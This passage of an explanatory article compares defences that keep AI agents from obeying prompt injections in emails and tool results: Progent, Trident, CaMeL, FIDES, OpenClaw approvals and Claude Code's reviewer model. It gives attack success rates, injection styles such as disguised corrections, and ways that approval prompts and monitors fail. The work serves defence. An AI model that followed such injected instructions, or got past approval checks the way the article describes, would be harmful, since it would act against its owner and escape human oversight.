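Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, lets the planner ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the list once instead of approving ten separate calls. With o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals or endorsements across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%.

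One endorsement grants more permission than ten approvals would, because it relabels the whole text as trusted, so the planner can also act on any line the user overlooked. An endorsement therefore works more like an amendment that lasts for the rest of the task. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing private data because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

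### Updating the policy after reading

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model change the policy as the task goes on. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in a to-do email from Alice. The model writes the first policy from the request alone, and that policy allows only a search for the email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be sent to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding permissions to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. After the lookup, the model restricts the posting permission to that account.

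The agent then reads an email with an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the instruction deceives the policy model, the model may also propose a permission to forward the inbox.

Progent handles this by comparing each proposed policy with the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether

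*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If the new policy *P*′ allows no calls that the current policy forbids, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval. The set of permitted calls can therefore never grow without approval, even if an attacker fully controls what the model proposes. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It matches the "⊆" version of the formula for policy changes, provided the approval comes from the owner.

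The solver can detect that a policy has expanded, but not whether the expansion is legitimate. Posting to the user's Slack and mailing the inbox to an outsider both count as expansions, and in both cases the model has read untrusted text before drafting the rule. Progent's protection against a bad expansion therefore depends on who approves it. An administrator can configure Progent to refuse every expansion, which is safe but would leave Alice's to-do list unfinished, or to approve every expansion automatically, which lets an email change the policy through the model. Villa and colleagues suggest that a separate model evaluate each update, but that would help only if the attacker's text couldn't manipulate that model too.

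On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence. The rate fell to 2.5% when Progent kept its first policy throughout, and to 1.0% when it updated the policy during the task and approved every update automatically. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so Shi and colleagues conclude that review takes users little effort. The share of expansions would probably be higher for tasks in which an email determines what to do.

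### Never widening a running task

In Cloudflare's 2026 proposal, *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock describes a system in which permissions can shrink during a task but never widen. The system sets the maximum permissions when the task starts, by combining an approved template for that kind of task with the rights of whoever started it and the rules of the resources' owners.

Reading sensitive data can trigger a reduction in an agent's permissions. Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. It is allowed to collect a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, file a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team's channel. When the report arrives, the host software withholds it from the agent until every checking component has confirmed that the agent can no longer contact the processor or its support desk. The agent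 then reads a note in one ledger with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The host software refuses, although the agent was allowed to file support cases when the task began.

If a template is too narrow, a reviewer can widen it for future tasks, but even a person can't widen the permissions of a task already running. Silverlock warns against treating repeated refusals as proof that a template needs widening, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

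Under this model, the office worker could authorise one task to read the caterer's email and then another to pay the invoice. The permissions would be clear, but anything unexpected in the email could require another task, and the worker would have to decide what to authorise each time. The approach better suits nightly accounts, which need roughly the same permissions every time. Silverlock presents an architecture without measurements, so it is unclear how often ordinary tasks would have to restart.

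### Trident's three models

Trident, published in November 2026, also writes policies only from trusted inputs and hides untrusted text from the planner. Its main addition is a type of permission whose details can be filled in after the task has started. It divides the work among three language models:

| Model | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The request, tool definitions, restricted answers about the data, and names that stand for hidden text | Proposed tool calls and questions about the data |
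| Data model | Untrusted text and a question about it | Answers in a fixed format |
| Policy model | The request, the administrator's rules and the tool definitions | The policy for the task |

A reference monitor checks every output. The data model has no tools and starts fresh with each question. The policy model never receives the planner's proposals, because the planner might pass on content an attacker influenced. It also never receives tool results or refusals.

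The monitor enforces three layers of policy:

- The **root policy** is the administrator's, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. In the caterer example, it allows mail within the company and to vendors' contacts on file, and payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file.
- The **task ceiling** narrows the root policy for one request. Here the policy model allows one payment, and mail to Jane and one vendor contact.
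- The **task policy** contains what the agent may do at the moment. At first, the agent may read Jane's email and reply to her, but it can't pay anyone.

These policies can count calls and remember earlier ones. That matters because several payments could each be under a limit but exceed it together.

The payment permission comes from a template with one blank, θ. The template allows a single payment of up to $5,000 to account θ, which must come from a vendor record on file. The administrator writes the templates, and the policy model can select or tighten them but can't loosen them or write its own. Before the agent reads the email, a solver checks that the permission stays within the task ceiling for every permitted value of θ.

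This resembles Mara's permission to send invoices to anyone on the client list. The rule exists from the start, and trusted data later determines whom it covers. Trident also tracks which tool, record and field each value came from, so an account number from another source can't fill the blank, even if that source is trusted.

### Paying the caterer

When the agent opens Jane's email, the monitor stores the text and gives the planner only a name for it. The planner then sends the data model a form with four questions. Two have restricted answers, which the planner receives: whether the email contains an invoice (yes or no) and which of the three vendors on file sent it. The other two answers, the invoice amount and a draft reply, stay hidden from the planner.

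Trident measures the attacker's possible influence in bits. An answer with *k* possible values costs log₂ *k* bits, so this form costs

1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 bits

which corresponds to 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs of answers. The cost is the same whichever answers come back. The monitor subtracts it from an influence budget, β. A second budget, σ, covers replies that could reveal something about hidden data by succeeding or failing, at one bit each.

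The data model identifies the vendor as Panera. The planner looks up Panera in the company's records, and the monitor fills θ with the account listed there. The agent can now make one payment to that account. A second template allows it to write to Panera's contact on file. After paying, the agent replies to the caterer and tells Jane that the job is done.

Neither injected line works. If the planner proposes paying the account in the email, the root policy rejects the payment because the account number is untrusted. The attendee list can't go to the outside address because that address isn't on file. The monitor blocks both calls without asking the user, so nobody has to recognise the fraud.

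Suppose the caterer also asks for a small damage fee. The root policy allows this payment, but it would exceed the task ceiling of one payment, so the monitor prompts the user to decide. The user can approve that exact payment or ask for an amendment that allows further payments to this vendor. The policy model drafts the amendment from the user's words, the solver checks it against the root policy, and the user confirms the exact text. The amendment expires when the task ends.

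The email could still cause the data model to name the wrong vendor, which would send the money to another company on file. It could also inflate the amount, because there is no trusted record of what the caterer charged. The cap limits that loss to $5,000, or less if the user gave a lower figure in the request.

### The two theorems

*Trident* proves two guarantees, with the proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean. The first, authority confinement, concerns which permissions can exist. Let *E*ₜ be the set of calls that the policies written by step *t* could allow, including every permitted way of filling the selected templates. Then at every step

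calls allowed now ⊆ *E*ₜ ⊆ calls the root policy can allow

*E*ₜ changes only at the start of the task and when the user confirms an amendment. Filling in a template makes a call available, but that call was already in *E*ₜ. This fits the formula for policy changes, with *E*ₜ as the policy that untrusted content can't affect. During a task, Trident widens the smaller set of calls the agent can make at the moment.

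Every executed call must pass the full root policy. An ordinary call must also pass the task ceiling and task policy. A call with the user's one-time approval can go beyond both, and a call under a confirmed amendment can go beyond the ceiling.

As an exception, the monitor approves a call on the user's behalf instead of asking if all of the call's inputs are trusted, even if the call goes beyond the task ceiling. The root policy is then the only firm limit. This could matter because an answer about an untrusted email may have led the planner to propose the call, even though every value in it came from a trusted source.

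The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each model receives only its specified inputs, and every tool call passes through the monitor.
- Tools accurately declare what they read and change, and the software tracks everything derived from untrusted data.
- The root policy stays fixed, the solver is sound, and the user and the approval screen are trustworthy.
- Tool calls run one at a time and finish.

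None of them requires a language model to behave well. But a bug in the monitor or a tool that misreports where its data came from could break the guarantee. The researchers verified selected parts of the monitor's program and left full verification to future work.

The second theorem, bounded influence, limits how many different courses an attacker can make the task take. An observable trace is the record of the planner's proposals, the replies it receives and the calls that run, without the contents of hidden text. If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same, all possible attacks together can produce at most

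2^(β+σ)

observable traces, rounded down. The reason is that an answer with *k* possible values creates at most *k* branches and costs at least log₂ *k* bits. When the budgets run out, no more branching is possible.

With β = 3 and σ = 2, the caterer task can have at most 2⁵ = 32 traces, but it actually has 10. A failed form gives one. If the answer is no invoice, the vendor answer can still take three values, which gives three more. If there is an invoice, payment to any of the three vendors can succeed or be refused, which gives six. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the trace, but the planner also gets no information from the email.

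In longer tasks the limit is much looser. In Trident's tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. A total of 24 bits allows nearly 17 million traces. The number of traces doesn't measure how harmful the worst one is, since a single bit can select a damaging action if the policy permits it. The policy's limits on payees and amounts therefore protect the user more directly than the budgets do.

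### How the designs compare

To compare these designs, Trident's developers built ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 40 tasks, the request leaves part of the plan to untrusted content. In three, it leaves the whole plan except where to look, and the other two serve as controls. Each task has two attacker goals, each written in four styles, which gives 360 attacked runs in each of three repetitions.

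They used four models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. They avoided the newest models because those resist the injections in such benchmarks too well to show what each defence adds. Without a defence, between 12.9% and 68.1% of attacks succeeded.

The table gives results for the two models on which the researchers tested every design. The attack rates assume that someone grants every approval request.

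| Design | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, Sonnet 4.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Successful attacks, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 7.0% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
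| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

CaMeL let no attacks through but rarely finished a task. Even without an attack, it completed the task in only 7.4% of runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with that model, it refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. CaMeL fixes its plan before reading any content, so it can't do much with these tasks, which were chosen because their plans depend on the content.

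Progent finished more tasks, but with every update approved, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of its runs across the four models. The policy model reads tool results, so a line injected into them can lead it to propose the permission the attack needs.

Trident's rate was at most 4.8% when every request was granted. The researchers also calculated the rate for a user who rejects any request that shows the attacker's call. That rate was zero for Trident with all four models, but still 5.8% to 11.9% for Progent, because some attacks on it went ahead without such a request.

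On Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of tasks, against 64.4% for Trident. Its lead came from the 18 tasks in which the right actions depend on the content, and it asked for approval about twice per run in those tasks. FIDES lets its planner read the text in such cases, which leaves the user's review as the only check on consequential calls. In Trident, an approved call still has to pass the root policy. With at most one approval per run, Trident was slightly ahead on Sonnet 4.5, at 57.3% against 54.7%.

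A search of the text each planner received supports the explanation for Trident's lower attack rate. The planners in the undefended agent and Progent typically received nearly all of the injected text. Trident's planner never received a piece of it longer than 46 characters. Any piece of 24 characters or more that it received also appeared in an unattacked run of the same task or in the planner's own proposals.

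Trident asked for approval 0.91 to 1.25 times per attacked run, compared with 1.17 to 3.29 for Progent. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of Trident's requests showed the attacker's call, so most interruptions concerned the user's own task. Trident cost more, at $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with $0.012 to $0.102 for Progent and $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. An average run took 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5.

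The researchers also attacked Trident with an automated search and with three styles of injection written to target its design. The most successful style disguised the attacker's details as a correction to an action the user had asked for. When every permission request was granted, it succeeded in 10.0% of runs, and in each of those runs a request had shown the attacker's call. Another style was meant to overwhelm the user with permission requests, but it had almost no effect on their number.

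### How far to trust the comparison

Trident's developers designed the benchmark around the problem their system addresses, and wrote its root policies and some of its forms by hand. For CaMeL and Progent, they used policies written for AgentDojo. These choices may have favoured Trident, so a test on tasks written by others would be valuable. The root policies probably don't explain much of the result. Trident with GPT-4.1 still completed 52.5% of attacked runs under generic root policies that allowed every read and required a task permission or an approval for every write. Its attack rate rose from 4.1% to 5.8% with every request granted.

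A gap in a root policy can still let an attack through. On AgentDojo, one of 909 attacks succeeded against Trident with gpt-oss-120b, because the root policy for Slack tasks let the agent visit any web page without approval.

The zero success rate with a reviewing user is a best case, because it assumes that the user notices every attacker's call, including one that looks like the expected payment with a different account number. Real users may also stop reading requests carefully after approving many harmless ones. The researchers estimate that if users approved one in ten of the requests that showed an attacker's call, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. But users are likely to make more mistakes on the most convincing requests, so the risk from a skilled attacker could be higher.

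The caterer request is also still hard to complete. It is the same kind of task as the 18 in which the content decides which actions to take, and Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs on those 18. The researchers read the records of 48 failed runs from across the benchmark. In 27, the planner had picked the wrong record, value or tool. In 18, the data model had returned a wrong answer or the planner had stopped too soon. Only one failed because Trident had hidden text the planner needed. More capable models might therefore complete more of these tasks without a looser policy.

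Requests such as "do what this email says" remain the most dangerous. With every approval granted, attacks on the three tasks of this type succeeded 13.9% to 27.8% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker's instruction in the email looks just like the instructions the user wanted the agent to follow, so the user has to decide.

Owners can reduce this risk by making the request more specific. If Mara asks her assistant to pay the caterer's invoice, up to $2,500, the policy model has an action and a limit before anything opens the email, and can lower the template's cap from $5,000 to $2,500.

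## Asking the owner for approval

However specific Mara's requests are, some actions will fall outside her permissions, and her assistant will have to ask her. This gives a stranger's text a way to affect the policy through her, because the formula for policy changes takes her decisions as given, and she bases them partly on what she sees on her screen. If *x* is the content the assistant has read and *s*(*x*) is the request it leads to, her decision is

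*u* = *h*(*s*(*x*))

where *h* is her judgement at that moment. No check on tool calls can remove *x* from this expression. The host software can make *s* accurate, and it can ask rarely enough that she still reads what it displays.

### Once or always

Many prompts offer both "allow once", which is an approval, and "always allow", which is an amendment. The two buttons usually sit side by side, and a tired owner might press "always allow" to avoid future interruptions rather than because they want the rule it creates.

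The size of the amendment depends on the software. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes three versions:

| What the owner approves | What "always allow" saves |
|---|---|
| A shell command | The same command with the same arguments, in the same folder |
| A tool on an MCP server, when OpenClaw runs Codex | That tool for that agent, with any arguments |
| A command in a scheduled job | The exact command, folder and environment, until someone changes the job |

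If Mara's mail tool came from an MCP server and this rule were her only protection, pressing "always allow" on a message to the tax adviser would also permit mail to the fourth address.

A rule can also be broader than its author intended. OSV's *OpenClaw's allow-always wrapper persistence could bypass future approvals and enable command execution* describes a February 2026 flaw in which "always allow" could save a rule broader than the command the owner had approved, so different commands could later run without a prompt. OpenClaw now ties these rules to exact arguments. Since version 2026.8.1 it also ties them to a folder, and older generated rules without a folder no longer work.

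An owner should be able to see a permission change before making it and find it afterwards. For scheduled jobs, OpenClaw's approval prompt shows the permission that "always allow" will save. A settings page lists each saved permission with the number of times the job has used it and a button to revoke it. These permissions last until the owner revokes them, unless someone has set an expiry date.

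Software should not infer an amendment from a run of approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. For instance, Mara could refuse the fourth address, or tell the assistant not to contact anyone new during this task. The broader refusal only narrows the policy, so the host software can apply it immediately.

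### What a sound prompt contains

Suppose the assistant proposes sending this week's invoice to the fourth address, and the reference monitor finds that the address isn't on Mara's list. If the model wrote the approval request, it might ask, "Send the invoice to the approved accounts contact?", which repeats the supplier's claim as the assistant's own. The host software should therefore write the request from the call itself, after resolving each value so that Mara sees a full email address instead of a display name, and the actual file instead of "the attachment".

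A good request might look like this:

| Item | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send one email, once | Proposed by the assistant |
| Recipient | The full fourth address, outside the firm | A supplier's email |
| Attachment | The name of the invoice file | Mara's invoice folder |
| Permanent recipients | No change | |

The last column shows her the one value that came from a stranger. Host software can fill in this column only if it tracks where each value came from, as Trident does.

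OpenClaw supports part of this design. The component responsible for an action can attach a summary that gives the number of recipients and whether they are outside the organisation, or the exact amount, currency and payee of a payment. OpenClaw never infers these facts from a message's wording. However, the documented fields don't include the source of each value, and if a component supplies no summary, OpenClaw shows an ordinary prompt.

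Shell commands are much harder to present well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Approval prompts contributed to 31 of them by showing commands but not their effects on files. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

An assistant that can control the screen might press the approval button itself. OpenClaw's Mac app keeps its approval windows out of the assistant's screenshots and blocks the assistant's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting. Pressing Return alone doesn't approve a request, in case the owner is typing when the window appears. These measures don't cover browser automation or other companies' automation tools on the same computer.

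### Tying consent to one call

Some time passes between the owner's answer and the action, and the call, the files it uses or the policy may change in between. Let *a*₀ be the call that Mara saw. The host software should run a call *a* only if

*a* = *a*₀

and only if her approval is still unused and the present policy doesn't forbid the call.

OpenClaw does this with stored execution plans when the assistant runs a command on a connected computer:

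1. Before asking, the host software prepares a plan containing the exact command, the folder and the session, and stores it with the request.
2. If the owner approves, the Gateway forwards the stored plan. It discards any edits made to the command, folder or session since the request, and rejects the run if the requested environment settings have changed.
3. Just before launch, the software checks that the command still leads to the same program. If the command runs a script, the software also checks that the script hasn't changed.
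4. The command must also pass the policy in force at that moment, so it won't run if the owner has withdrawn the permission while the prompt was open.

An "allow once" approval can't authorise a second run, and a late answer can't restart a cancelled task. If no approval screen is available, OpenClaw refuses the command by default.

OpenClaw describes its file check as best-effort because a script can load other files. When OpenClaw can't identify exactly one local file that an interpreter would run, it won't let an approval authorize the command.

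GitLab's *CVE-2026-32065* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which an approval prompt could show one program's name while a different program ran. The fix for such flaws is to tie approval to the exact program and arguments, and to check both again at launch. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP in which the program that holds the credentials makes this check itself.

### How much attention owners pay

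Even an accurate prompt protects owners only if they read it. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) examined the permission lists that Android then displayed before installing an app, using an internet survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

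Coding assistants ask for approval far more often than people install phone apps. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). High approval rates alone don't prove that users weren't paying attention, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do object when they can easily judge a request.

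Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real owners may refuse more often, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, but these lower stakes less easily explain the decline during a session.

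People describe their own behaviour more favourably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third had become less careful over time. Most said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee explained why careful reading is hard to sustain: "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

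People without software backgrounds did better in a short test with plain descriptions, but not well enough for their approval to be a reliable safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, so an approval wasn't necessarily a lapse. But 35.3% also let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

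### Predicting the owner's answer

If people's choices are consistent, software could learn to make some of them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant should share with various tools. They then built a predictor that combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people.

The predictor was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of cases where it was most confident. A program that always said yes would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were grants. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the predictor did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. It became useful after seeing answers to between one and four queries, when its accuracy reached 77.7%.

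Wrongly sharing data is also worse than wrongly withholding it, and the predictor would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. The test used only answers of "always share" and "never share", leaving out the cases where people wanted to decide each time.

Even a perfect predictor of people's choices would reproduce their mistakes. Wu and colleagues deliberately included data that a task didn't need. When participants wrongly judged such data necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Only 3.0% of participants never shared too much. A predictor trained on these choices learns what people tend to click, which may differ from what they would want if they understood the request. It could sensibly fill in a suggested answer or refuse on the owner's behalf. But if it could grant new access, the system would be treating a guess about what Mara wants as a change Mara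 had made.

### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a review by a second model. Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without review. The second model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

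The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results, so hostile text in a web page never reaches the reviewer directly. It also removes the main model's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision. Without this information, the reviewer can't determine where some values came from. For example, if the assistant tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant looked the number up or invented it.

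The review has two stages. A quick check leans towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. Anthropic's earlier post gives these error rates:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 made by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

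The second stage removes most false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, partly because auto mode doesn't review some file edits.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistook something in the conversation for consent. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite a shared project's history. Checking a record of exact approvals is a more reliable way to tell whether an action is authorised than having a model interpret the conversation.

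Later tests were more favourable. In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. When the company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer, it missed 12% of the attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of them. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

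Adding a person after the reviewer would have helped very little in the planted-command test. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. The other 110, or 10.4% of the total, got past both. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16.

Yan's study shows the same weakness. In one group, a model reviewed each action and asked the participant about any it didn't allow. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved them 46.1% of the time.

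### Permission from the owner's own act

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed building permission into something the user is already doing. In this design, the operating system provides a button that an app can place in its window but can't press or disguise. When the user presses the camera button, this takes the photo and gives the app access to the camera. The app doesn't need permanent access, and the user doesn't have to answer a separate question.

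Several of Mara's tasks could work this way. If the assistant needs an invoice, the host software can open a file picker, and her choice gives the assistant access to that file alone. If a message needs a new recipient, she can choose one from her address book. The assistant could also write drafts, and she would press "Send" herself.

These acts provide different levels of protection. When Mara picks a recipient herself, the choice doesn't come from the supplier's text. But if she presses "Send" on a draft that already contains an address, she may overlook the address, as she might in an approval prompt. The host software could leave the recipient blank whenever the address came from untrusted content, or display the address and its source beside the button.

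The approach fits best where Mara would choose a file, a person or a payee anyway. It doesn't suit work the assistant does overnight, or a search for documents she doesn't know exist, because she takes no action that could grant the permission. Picking two hundred files by hand would also defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

For longer tasks, the owner could also approve a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a design that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision about an abstract plan. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they think more about plans. But a plan made before the assistant opens an email can't name a recipient who appears only in that email.

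### Deciding which questions to ask

Better standing rules are the simplest way to reduce prompts. Because of Mara's list of three recipients, the assistant already doesn't have to ask her about every invoice. The best evidence against relying on such rules comes from Yan's study, in which one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but once Yan included the time spent setting them, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, so this group blocked fewer of them than the group that decided on every action.

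The study doesn't isolate the cause, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules. The rules were also very coarse. Few people want to allow or forbid all spending, so "ask" was often the only reasonable answer. A rule that names three recipients or sets a $50 limit is easier to commit to, though the study didn't test such rules. Owners may need help writing narrow rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules covered programs such as Python that can run almost anything. Host software could propose the narrowest rule that covers the present task and let the owner widen it. This approach works much better for recipients and amounts than for shell commands.

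Supporters of model review can point to the large gap between 89% and 13.6%. The objection is that if the reviewer can grant permission, a language model again decides what the assistant may do, which is the problem the separation was meant to solve. An attacker can choose actions that look innocent to the reviewer. Withholding tool results from the reviewer reduces this risk but can't remove it, because untrusted content still influences the calls it judges.

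The reply is to let the reviewer refuse actions but never expand the policy. If *R* is the set of actions it accepts, the assistant may take only the actions in

*P* ∩ *R*

Then, if the reviewer is deceived, Mara still has the protection of *P*, and a good reviewer can stop a confidential invoice from going to the wrong permitted recipient. Auto mode also lets the reviewer approve actions instead of the user. That may be reasonable for a programmer who would otherwise approve 97% of prompts or turn the prompts off. Mara gains much less from it because her assistant has a narrow job.

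Reversibility is a poor guide to harm, so prompting only for irreversible acts would not reliably reserve the owner's attention for the worst mistakes. Mara's assistant would ask about each invoice, because nobody can undo a sent email. Anthropic already applies this approach to some deletions in Claude Code, where no allow rule can pre-approve the removal of certain critical folders. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone.

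Combining the rule with a precise policy solves most of this. Mara has already decided about her three recipients, so the assistant needs to ask only before a disclosure outside that list. It can read, sort and draft without asking, provided the host software also tracks where private information goes. Trident's users still answered about one request per run on tasks designed to be difficult, but Mara's routine invoices should need far fewer. Each request could offer "allow once" as the only way to approve, leaving permanent changes to the settings page. Mara would then have to add the fourth address deliberately, when no task was waiting for her answer.
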